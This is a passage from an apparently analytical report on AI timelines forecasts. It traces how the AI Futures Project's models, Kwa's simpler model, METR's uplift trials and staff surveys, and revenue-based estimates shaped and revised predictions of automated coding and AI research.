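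In every model, 2027 was among the most likely single years, but it was not the median of anyone's overall judgement. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers for comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of a new one, which made the later revision look bigger than it was.

The second method assumes that compute growth falls to half its usual rate from 2029, because companies would struggle to keep raising their spending without an SC. It also assumes that the human-driven part of progress slows by half from about 2028, as companies hire more slowly. *Comments on AI 2027* calls the forecast for the years after 2028 implausible, because compute would still grow 2.35x a year. If computation per dollar grows 1.4x a year, spending on compute would have to grow about 1.7x a year,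 or roughly 180-fold in ten years.

That is hard to believe, so the later dates in the forecast are probably too early. The median is less affected. When Lifland revised the compute schedule in May 2025, the median moved by two months under the second method and did not change under the first.

### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long criticism of the model and its code. The main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then:

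time for n doublings = T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If d is below 1, the total time the doublings take never exceeds T / (1 − d), however many there are. With T at 4.5 months and d at 0.9, the limit is 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. This date doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so it would be the same for a model that could only do 15-nanosecond tasks in early 2025 as for one that could do 15-minute tasks.

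In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025), the AI Futures Project replies that the starting horizon shouldn't be changed without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as horizons get longer, a weaker model would start with slower doublings, and the whole curve would shift to a later date. This resolves the paradox, but it doesn't show that doublings get easier or that 10 percent is the right amount. The AI Futures Project admits it had spent little time choosing the function.

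Titotal also showed that very different curves fit METR's data about equally well. One reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, while another reaches only a few months. The authors agreed, and said their case for the superexponential curve relied more on two conceptual arguments than on the data.

The first is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the trend must eventually bend upwards. However, METR's horizon depends on how often the AI succeeds, not on whether it beats people, so an AI could beat people at every length and still have a finite horizon because it fails more than a fifth of the longest tasks. The authors think this unlikely, but even if they are right, the argument does not establish when the bend begins, and that could be long after the milestone.

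The second argument is that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills as tasks get longer. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes many separate pieces of knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of the same planning and error correction. Lifland tried to quantify this without looking at what his numbers implied for the model. Comparing hours with weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. By his estimates, the original curve bends too sharply at short horizons and too little at long ones.

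Another test is to run the model backwards and see whether it matches the past. Titotal found that the superexponential version matched badly. The forecasters traced much of the problem to a mistake in how their code increased AI's contribution to research. Halfway to an SC, AI should have sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.87, but the code used 3.06. With the mistake fixed, the superexponential curve matches the past much better and the steady one worse. The forecasters say the better match was luck, because they had not run this test before publishing.

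Fixing that mistake delayed the median by nine months. Taking better account of diminishing returns to research delayed it by 13 months in the first method. With all the fixes, Lifland's median in the first method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

The authors call such corrections normal in a young field, and say that a flawed model is better than intuition alone. That is fair, and 30 percent is still a lot. But the corrections almost doubled the wait, from 28 months to 55, and most of them did not come from new evidence about AI. The original intervals were wide enough to include the corrected median, which is a good reason to give them more weight than the headline year.

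### From calendar time to effective compute

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, appeared at the end of December 2025. Like Cotra's and Davidson's models, it forecasts when effective compute will reach a required level, but it takes that level from METR's time horizon trend. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the model uses the time horizon only to set this requirement, and biological anchors could be used instead.

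The model first matches each horizon in METR's trend with an amount of effective compute instead of a release date, using an estimate of how effective compute would have grown with only people doing the research. Each doubling of the horizon then requires a certain number of orders of magnitude more effective compute. With the group's median setting for d, 0.92, each doubling requires 8 percent fewer orders of magnitude than the one before.

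The conversion lets the forecast respond to changes in compute growth. If companies run short of chips, a forecast based on effective compute predicts that long horizons will arrive later, while one based on calendar time stays the same. One reader of the post thought calendar time would still be the better predictor until AI was close to automating coding, because Moore's law had tracked time more closely than it tracked investment. Another cited a study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. The two predictors are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially, and the choice between them matters most if growth in compute slows.

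The second step is to choose the 80 percent horizon that would be enough for an Automated Coder (AC). Daniel Kokotajlo chose three years, while Lifland chose around 130 years. Both seem too long for replacing programmers, as one reader objected, and Kokotajlo agreed about the 130-year figure. The thresholds are long partly to allow for what METR's tasks leave out, such as unwritten knowledge of a company's code.

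The third step is to extend the curve to that threshold and read off the effective compute required for an AC.

The fourth is to estimate how much coding AI can do before then. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. The group sets this curve to reach 100 percent at the requirement and to match the group's estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.

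The rest of the model turns this share into faster research. Tasks that people still do hold back the total, as in Davidson's model, and extra coders working in parallel help less and less, so that 100 times as much coding labour is worth about as much as coders who are ten times as fast. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. Software efficiency, S, then improves as follows:

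growth rate of S = S^(−β) × research taste × experiment throughput

β sets how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Better software raises effective compute, which feeds back into the share of coding that AI can do. The AC arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement.

With Lifland's inputs, the model's median for an AC was late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, with an 80 percent interval from mid-2027 to 2085. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model's median was 2029, and he moved his own to 2030. With steady doubling and Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, the model's median was 2034.

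A reader objected that the arguments for the superexponential curve might be about METR's measuring scale rather than how useful AI is. If METR's horizons shoot up sooner than expected as effective compute grows, METR would measure a longer horizon at a given level of effective compute, but AI at that level need not be more useful to a programmer. If the arguments are about the scale, they should lower the compute requirement by less than they do in the model.

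Lifland replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that AI can automate coding. This would be convincing if the horizon were measured on real projects. But the model uses an imagined extension of METR's tasks to ones that take years, and nobody knows what those tasks would be like, so the objection deserves some weight.

### Why the median moved by five years

The group compared the models by running both with Lifland's median inputs and the same milestone, the SC. The old model, with the superexponential curve, gave January 2027, and the new one gave December 2031. The table below gives the group's rough breakdown of the five-year difference, and its last column shows what each change affects.

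| Change | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates for inputs, mostly about how horizons grow | 1 year | Mainly the compute requirement |
| Less help from AI before the SC | 2 years | Growth of effective compute |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | 1 year | Growth of effective compute |
| Including experiment compute | 1 year | Growth of effective compute |

The two years attributed to AI's help have several causes. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. The new model assumes that faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. The old model also overestimated the help from AI that was only partway to an SC, partly because of the coding mistake described above.

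New data played a small part. The group attributes 0.6 years of the first row to 80 percent horizons rising more slowly in 2025 than it had predicted, and says that improvements to the model changed its views more than the evidence did. About four of the five years came from expecting slower growth, rather than from thinking coding much harder to automate.

### The first quarter of 2026

Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts back to earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for an AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These starting points are a few months earlier than the rounded ones in the December post. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier.

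The group switched to METR's revised task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for an automated coder (AC) from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A simplified calculation shows how much the two changes to Kokotajlo's inputs matter. It assumes that the best model of February 2026 had an 80 percent horizon of one hour and that effective compute grows at a constant rate. Reaching a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, takes about 11 doublings, and reaching three years takes about 12.5. The table shows how many months each would take, first if every doubling takes the same time and then if each takes 8 percent less time than the last.

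| First doubling | Horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 8% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 69 | 45 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 60 | 41 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 50 | 32 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 44 | 30 |

The doubling time affects the forecast far more than the threshold does, on both the steady and the superexponential curves. With steady doubling every four months, lowering the threshold from three years to one moves the forecast about six months earlier. With the threshold at one year, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 moves it about 16 months earlier. On the superexponential curve, the same changes move it about two and a half months and 11 months earlier, respectively.

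The last column comes close to Kokotajlo's actual medians. Counting from February 2026, 45 months leads to late 2029 and 30 months to mid-2028. The match is partly luck, because the full model also includes faster research and slower growth in compute, which shift the date in opposite directions. With steady doubling and the new inputs, the AC would arrive in late 2029, so the shape of the curve still changes the forecast by more than a year after the update.

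In this model, a shorter doubling time for horizons mostly lowers the compute requirement. If horizons double more quickly while effective compute grows at the same rate, each doubling must take less effective compute. At 10.7x growth a year, effective compute grows by 3.8 orders of magnitude in 45 months and by 2.6 in 30 months. Starting from a training run of 1e26 FLOP, the requirement for an AC therefore falls from about 7e29 to 4e28 in 2026 FLOP. In 2020 FLOP, with algorithms improving 3x a year, it falls from about 5e32 to 3e31.

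These figures depend on assumptions that the group did not publish, but they can be roughly compared with the older estimates. The lower figure is close to the 6e31 that Aschenbrenner's count implies for automated AI research, although an AC is an easier target. It is also within half an order of magnitude of Cotra's short-horizon anchor. Converting at 10x a year instead of 3x would make the lower figure over 1,000 times larger.

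Part of the faster trend behind the update came from METR's change of tasks, and the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon was very uncertain. But the revision of the doubling time has held up well, since METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 is shorter than either forecaster's new figure. The change of threshold is harder to check because it was a judgement about what a one-year horizon would mean, and no AI has come near a horizon that long.

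The AI Futures Project also pointed to the use of coding agents outside benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Code had annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. That makes it less likely that the trend is just an artefact of METR's tasks, though people can pay for a very useful assistant that is still far from replacing them.

### A model with eight parameters

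The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa thought this made it hard to understand and too sensitive to the time horizon, so he built a version with eight, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. His main complaint was about d, the parameter that sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing d alone could move the larger model's date for an AC from 2028 to 2049.

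Kwa's model does without time horizons. It has two equations:

yearly gain in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is human research labour, and f is the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do half of all the tasks, the effect is the same as doubling the number of people. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and compute help. As in the larger model, β makes progress harder as software improves.

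In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The parameter v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Going from 50 percent automation to 73 percent takes e^(1/v) times as much effective compute. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so this factor is between 4.5 and 67.

Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026. With that share and 1/v both in the middle of their ranges, reaching 99 percent takes 6.3 more orders of magnitude of effective compute. He also assumed that software initially improved 5x a year and compute grew 2.6x, so effective compute grew 13x a year. At that pace, AI would reach 99 percent in 5.7 years, in late 2031. With 1/v at the ends of its range, it would take three years or a little over eight.

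In the full model, all of these rates change. Growth in compute and hiring slows around 2029, software gets harder to improve, and automation speeds up research. The model's median date for 99 percent automation is 2032, though Kwa's text gives both the middle and the end of that year.

In this model, with α and ζ in the middle of their ranges, going from 37.5 to 99 percent automation makes research only 2.4 times as fast, because research speed rises much less than in proportion to labour. Growth in compute alone nearly doubles the pace each year at first. Even so, the date barely changes when Kwa varies the relative importance of labour and compute. He explains that both contribute to progress and both grow quickly, labour through automation and compute by assumption.

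He chose several assumptions to make the forecast later. In his model, AI never automates the last fraction of the work. The model doesn't use horizons, which could otherwise rise sharply, and it has no separate research taste that could become superhuman. It still reaches 99 percent in 2032, which is some evidence that forecasts of the early 2030s don't depend on the superexponential curve.

Kwa's model and the larger model provide weaker evidence than two independent models would, because Kwa took his inputs partly from other timelines models and from asking around. He spent about 15 hours on the work. Some of the larger model's uncertainty about d has also moved into v, and nobody has measured d or v. Kwa could not usefully test his model on the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

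The dates also refer to different milestones, and Kwa's is harder to reach. The 2032 date for 99 percent automation is compatible with Lifland's mid-2030 date for an AC. It is less clearly compatible with Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date, because the two milestones would then be four years apart.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. He defines a wall as growth in compute and staff slowing around 2030 while companies find nothing new to scale up. This is a large exception, since both his model and AI 2027 already expect growth to slow around then. His model also gives dates after 2036 if, within his own ranges, automation responds slowly to effective compute and returns diminish sharply.

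He suggested measuring how much AI speeds up real work, which should be a better indicator of automation than a time horizon. The AI Futures Project made a similar change in August 2026. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists the unclear threshold and the disputed curve among the "huge weaknesses" of the horizon method, and adds estimates based on coding uplift and revenue.

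## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up research

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up human work. It counts only the help people get on real projects, so it is closer to what forecasters of automated research want to know than a time horizon, which describes what AI can do in a test. Uplift is hard to measure, and estimates for software developers in 2025 and 2026 range from 0.84x, meaning AI slowed them down, to 4x. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast relies heavily on uplift. In the simplest form of the forecast, starting from an uplift of 1.2x instead of 2x delays the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder (AC) by about a year.

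### The trial of 2025

The most careful study is also the least favourable to AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks that their projects needed, such as bug fixes, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

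Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, which means they worked at 0.84x their normal speed. They had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20 percent, equivalent to working at 1.25x their normal speed. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted reductions of 39 and 38 percent, respectively.

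Earlier experiments had found that AI helped, but many used artificial exercises, such as writing a basic web server. Others measured output by lines of code or completed changes, which AI can increase by making code wordier or splitting work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each task before the coin flip.

The study examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and knew their own code very well. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and relied on unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions.

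Engineers at AI companies also work on large codebases they know well, so the result partly applies to them. But researchers write a lot of new code for short experiments, and Becker and colleagues thought AI might help much more with small new projects. The models tested are also long out of date. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the speedup developers believed they got and the measured effect is a more lasting result, and a good reason to be wary of surveys.

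### The follow-up and the tasks it missed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, an uplift of 1.2x, and the new ones took 4 percent less, an uplift of 1.04x. Both confidence intervals extend to tasks taking 9 percent longer with AI, so neither group's result rules out zero effect.

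*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of productivity research, wrongly describes METR's estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged. The estimate had gone from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster. METR wrote the new figure as a speedup of "-18%", which is easy to misread.

The true uplift was probably higher, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

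Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to 1.9 hours each and the other three to 12 minutes each, so the whole list takes 13.9 hours instead of 20, an uplift of 1.44x. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured uplift is only 1.05x.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

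METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and notes that these problems seem to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. This limits the error in the average. But the developers missing from the trial are the most enthusiastic AI users, who may be the most similar to an AI company's staff.

### A trial without a no-AI group

One way around the refusals is to let everyone use AI and compare two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that further trains an existing model. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

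The pilot measures uplift relative to Opus 4.6, not relative to working by hand. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as working by hand on this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. The task also has a clear score, like those in RE-Bench, and AI tends to do best on such tasks. Still, the pilot is the best experimental evidence that uplift on AI engineering rose substantially during 2026, and it does not rely on people's impressions of their own speed.

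### What staff and experts report

Self-reports from AI companies are much higher than the trial results. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and a geometric mean of 4x with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because they used different averages and the first covered people selected from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second polled 130 people. Heavy users probably gain more than most, so the difference in samples could make the rise look smaller than it was.

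Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people about Claude Opus 4.6 and used the answers in a report on the risks of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the survey provided little evidence for this.

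Between February and April 2026, METR ran a larger survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. It asked how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work (METR, 2026). The median answer was 3x for speed but between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

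Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, privately estimated that AI gives a 1.7x uplift to all the human labour in AI research and development. The AI Futures Project cites this figure and presumes that his estimate for coding alone would be higher. His estimate falls between the results of the trials and those of the staff surveys, but he has not published his reasoning.

Some studies estimate the speedup from records of finished work rather than from people's own impressions. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an unaided engineer would need for each change to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent. By these estimates, on 8 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the core engineers produced work that would have taken an unaided engineer more than 24 hours, up from 2 percent a year earlier. METR (2026) applied a similar method to records of seven staff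 members using Claude Code and estimated time savings of 1.5x to 13x. Both organisations treat such figures as upper bounds, because people would not have done all of this work without AI.

### Coding speed, research speed and the pace of progress

People change what they do when AI speeds up some tasks, so uplift depends on which tasks one counts. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on code. A document always takes an hour, while a code change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The engineer writes four documents a day either way, but AI raises the number of code changes from 0.8 to four.

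With AI, the work that used to fill an eight-hour day would take 4.8 hours, an uplift of 1.67x. The work now done in a day with AI would take 24 hours without it, an uplift of 3x. The rise in the value of a day's work lies between these, and is 2.24x if value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff have the new work in mind when they answer surveys, which would make their answers overstate the rise in value.

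Coding is also only part of research. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff were doing from the company's report that they merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. His simplest model is:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at a half. If AI helps only with coding, eight times as much code gives √8, or 2.8 times as much research. The answer stays between 2.75x and 2.91x across a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can substitute for other work.

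The larger uncertainty is how much the extra code is worth. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task. If the same is true at Anthropic, and AI helps most with the less important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2x. There are also signs of lower quality elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers at many companies, where review times, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than individual output. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

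More research labour does not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt:

speed-up in AI progress = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

Under the formula, with compute unchanged, Greenblatt's labour uplift of 1.7x makes progress 1.3 times as fast, and Kwa's 2.5x makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes a labour uplift of 3.5x. The 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in April would therefore more than double the pace if it applied to all research labour, but Anthropic wrote that month that the effect was "well short of" a doubling. The most likely explanation is that the 4x overstates the uplift for research as a whole, though the formula could also be wrong.

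In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR measured progress itself and estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9x, with a confidence interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. This figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other developers' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI.

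If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1x to 1.9x, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. By the formulas, that speedup requires a labour uplift of 2.6x and, if AI helps only with coding, a coding uplift of almost 7x, which seems too high given the other evidence. AI probably also helps with the rest of research, and one forecaster at the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. METR's estimate of the pace could also be too high for research in general, since it covers well-specified tasks.

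Even so, the assessment surprised some close observers. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one indicator in a private version of the same report.

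The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra explains that the company meets it when capabilities improve twice as fast as the best rate they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The threshold doesn't measure whether AI can replace programmers, so a company could cross it without having an automated coder (AC).

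### From uplift to a compute requirement

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gave uplift more weight than time horizon or revenue in estimating how much effective compute an automated coder (AC) needs. It is easier to say how much AI should speed up coding by the time it can replace a company's programmers than to say how long a task it should be able to complete.

In the group's full model, forecasters now enter their estimates of how much uplift AI provides today and how fast that uplift is rising. The model combines these estimates with an assumption about how coding tasks vary in difficulty to produce a curve of coding automation against effective compute, which gives the effective compute required for an AC.

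A simpler version needs only three numbers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI, since an uplift of 1x means no help at all. The time left is:

months = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x now and 20x at AC, with the gain (uplift minus 1) doubling every five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the uplift is now 1.2x, the higher estimate from METR's second trial, the gain has to grow from 0.2 to 19, which takes 6.6 doublings, or 33 months.

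| Uplift now | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 31 months | 44 months | 62 months |
| 1.2x | 23 months | 33 months | 46 months |
| 2x | 15 months | 21 months | 30 months |
| 4x | 9 months | 13 months | 19 months |

The choice of uplift threshold for AC matters less. Using the full model's 32x instead of Kokotajlo's 20x adds less than four months to his estimate of 21 months. He prefers 20x because an AI could replace programmers while doing some tasks less efficiently than they do.

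His figure of 2x is a compromise. He treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound and also considers Greenblatt's 1.7x and the staff survey's 4x. The 2x figure seems reasonable for August, but METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest it may have been too low.

The doubling time has weaker support. In Anthropic's surveys the gain rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or about one every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well above the usual trend for Anthropic's models. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to Greenblatt and to his own colleague Eli Lifland.

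The group argues that staff optimism would not affect the doubling time much unless the bias had grown. This is true if staff always overstate the gain (the uplift minus 1) by the same factor, but not if they overstate the whole uplift by the same factor. If staff gave figures 20 percent too high in both surveys, the true uplifts would be 1.04x and 3.3x, and the gain would have grown 56-fold instead of 12-fold. When the starting uplift is close to 1x, small errors in it greatly change the trend.

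METR's survey suggests slower growth. Its respondents put the value of AI to their work at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, so the gain above 1x had a doubling time of about seven months. They expected only 2.5x by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of 20 months. At that pace, Kokotajlo's 4.2 doublings would take seven years. Most respondents do not work at leading AI companies, and their forecast may have been too cautious, but nothing in the survey supports a doubling time as short as five months.

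These estimates can be converted into compute by assuming that effective compute grows 10.7x a year, or about one order of magnitude. Starting at 1.2x instead of 2x adds 12 months, which raises the requirement for an AC about tenfold. By the same simplified arithmetic, Kokotajlo's time horizon inputs from the spring gave a requirement of about 4e28 FLOP with early 2026 algorithms. The new method, using his uplift inputs, gives a similar figure of about 2e28 FLOP after allowing for half a year of growth.

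The result also depends on how fast effective compute is growing. The group had previously assumed that people were doing all the research. It dropped this assumption in August because AI had begun to help noticeably, so each doubling of a trend probably takes more effective compute than the group had thought. If effective compute grows 1.7 times as fast in orders of magnitude, Kokotajlo's 21 months cover 3.1 orders of magnitude instead of 1.8. The effective compute requirement is then about 20 times higher, but the predicted date stays the same because the simple method extrapolates uplift over time.

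### Revenue and the agreement between methods

The AI Futures Project's third method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. This revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue the leading developer would have when it first developed an AC.

Revenue is harder to inflate than a survey answer because it reflects what customers will pay for. But it also depends on prices, how much compute a company reserves for customers, and how much business it takes from rivals. Todd notes that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, then at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. Growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which was growing about 10x a year, became a larger share of the total.

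The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's revenue growth to slow and uses a median rate of 5x to 7x a year, at which revenue takes 14 to 17 months to grow tenfold. If its guess for revenue at AC is ten times too high, the forecast date will be more than a year too late. Nobody has a good way to estimate that revenue, since customers might spend enormous sums on AI that still needs programmers, or a company might keep its first AC for its own research.

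With Kokotajlo's inputs, the estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for an automated coder (AC). He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would give, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because the three methods use different data and could easily have disagreed by years.

However, the three methods are less independent than they look. One person chose the thresholds for all of them, with the same general view of how close AI was to replacing programmers. The group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs. All three methods use the same projections of compute, hiring and AI's help with research, so an error in those projections would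 shift all the results in the same direction. Each method also extrapolates a trend from a short period of unusually rapid progress.

The inputs could also be chosen quite differently. With Kokotajlo's time horizon and revenue estimates but METR's 1.2x and a seven-month doubling time, the simple uplift method would give 46 months instead of 21, and the agreement would disappear.

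## Whether the revisions run in one direction

The agreement between Kokotajlo's three methods lasted less than three months. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts sharply earlier, and all of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. A year before, the group had been moving its dates later.

If revisions mostly went one way, readers could correct a new forecast by shifting it in that direction. Checking whether they did requires a list of the revisions and some idea of how an unbiased person's forecasts would move.

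### The record since 2020

The last column of the table shows whether the forecaster changed the compute requirement, the growth rate or the milestone.

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone or quantity | Old figure | New figure | Main reason | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 2050 | 2040 | Automating AI research would be enough | Mostly milestone |
| 2023 | Davidson, compared with Cotra | All cognitive tasks | 2053 | 2043 | AI speeds up research | Growth |
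| Early 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 | 2028 | New modelling | Unclear |
| Apr 2025 | Erdil | All remote work | none | about 2045 | Slow economic spread, scarce experiments | Not a revision |
| 2025 | Crox, with Davidson's model | All cognitive tasks | about 2040 | 2030 | New data on compute and algorithms | Growth and requirement |
| Aug 2025 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI R&D by the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% | No large jump in 2025 | Growth |
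| Dec 2025 | Lifland | Automated coding | 2030 (SC) | mid-2032 (AC) | Less help from early AI | Mostly growth |
| Dec 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI, then AC | 2028 | 2030 | Less help from early AI | Growth and milestone |
| Mar 2026 | Cotra | 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | over 100 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | Growth |
| Apr 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | late 2029 | mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons | Mostly requirement |
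| Apr 2026 | Lifland | AC | early 2032 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons | Mostly requirement |
| 2026 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 | 15% | just under 30% | Success on very large coding tasks | Growth and requirement |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | Algorithmic progress | 3x a year | 10x a year | Later training stages included | Growth, partly by definition |
| Aug 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | AC | mid-2028 and mid-2030 | slightly earlier | Uplift and revenue | Requirement and conditions |
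| Nov 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | end of 2028 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic | Mostly growth |

Kokotajlo's first row explains why the timeline in AI 2027 is earlier than his median when it was published. Lifland recalls in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 by publication, but the group kept the old dates because rewriting the story would have taken a long time.

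Ege Erdil argued for much later dates in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, an essay that Epoch AI published in April 2025. His median date for automating all remote work was around 2045. He thought that economic trends suggested a longer wait, and that automated researchers would run short of compute for experiments before they could cause an explosion in software progress. He had also predicted faster progress in 2025, so his long timeline did not come from expecting AI to stall.

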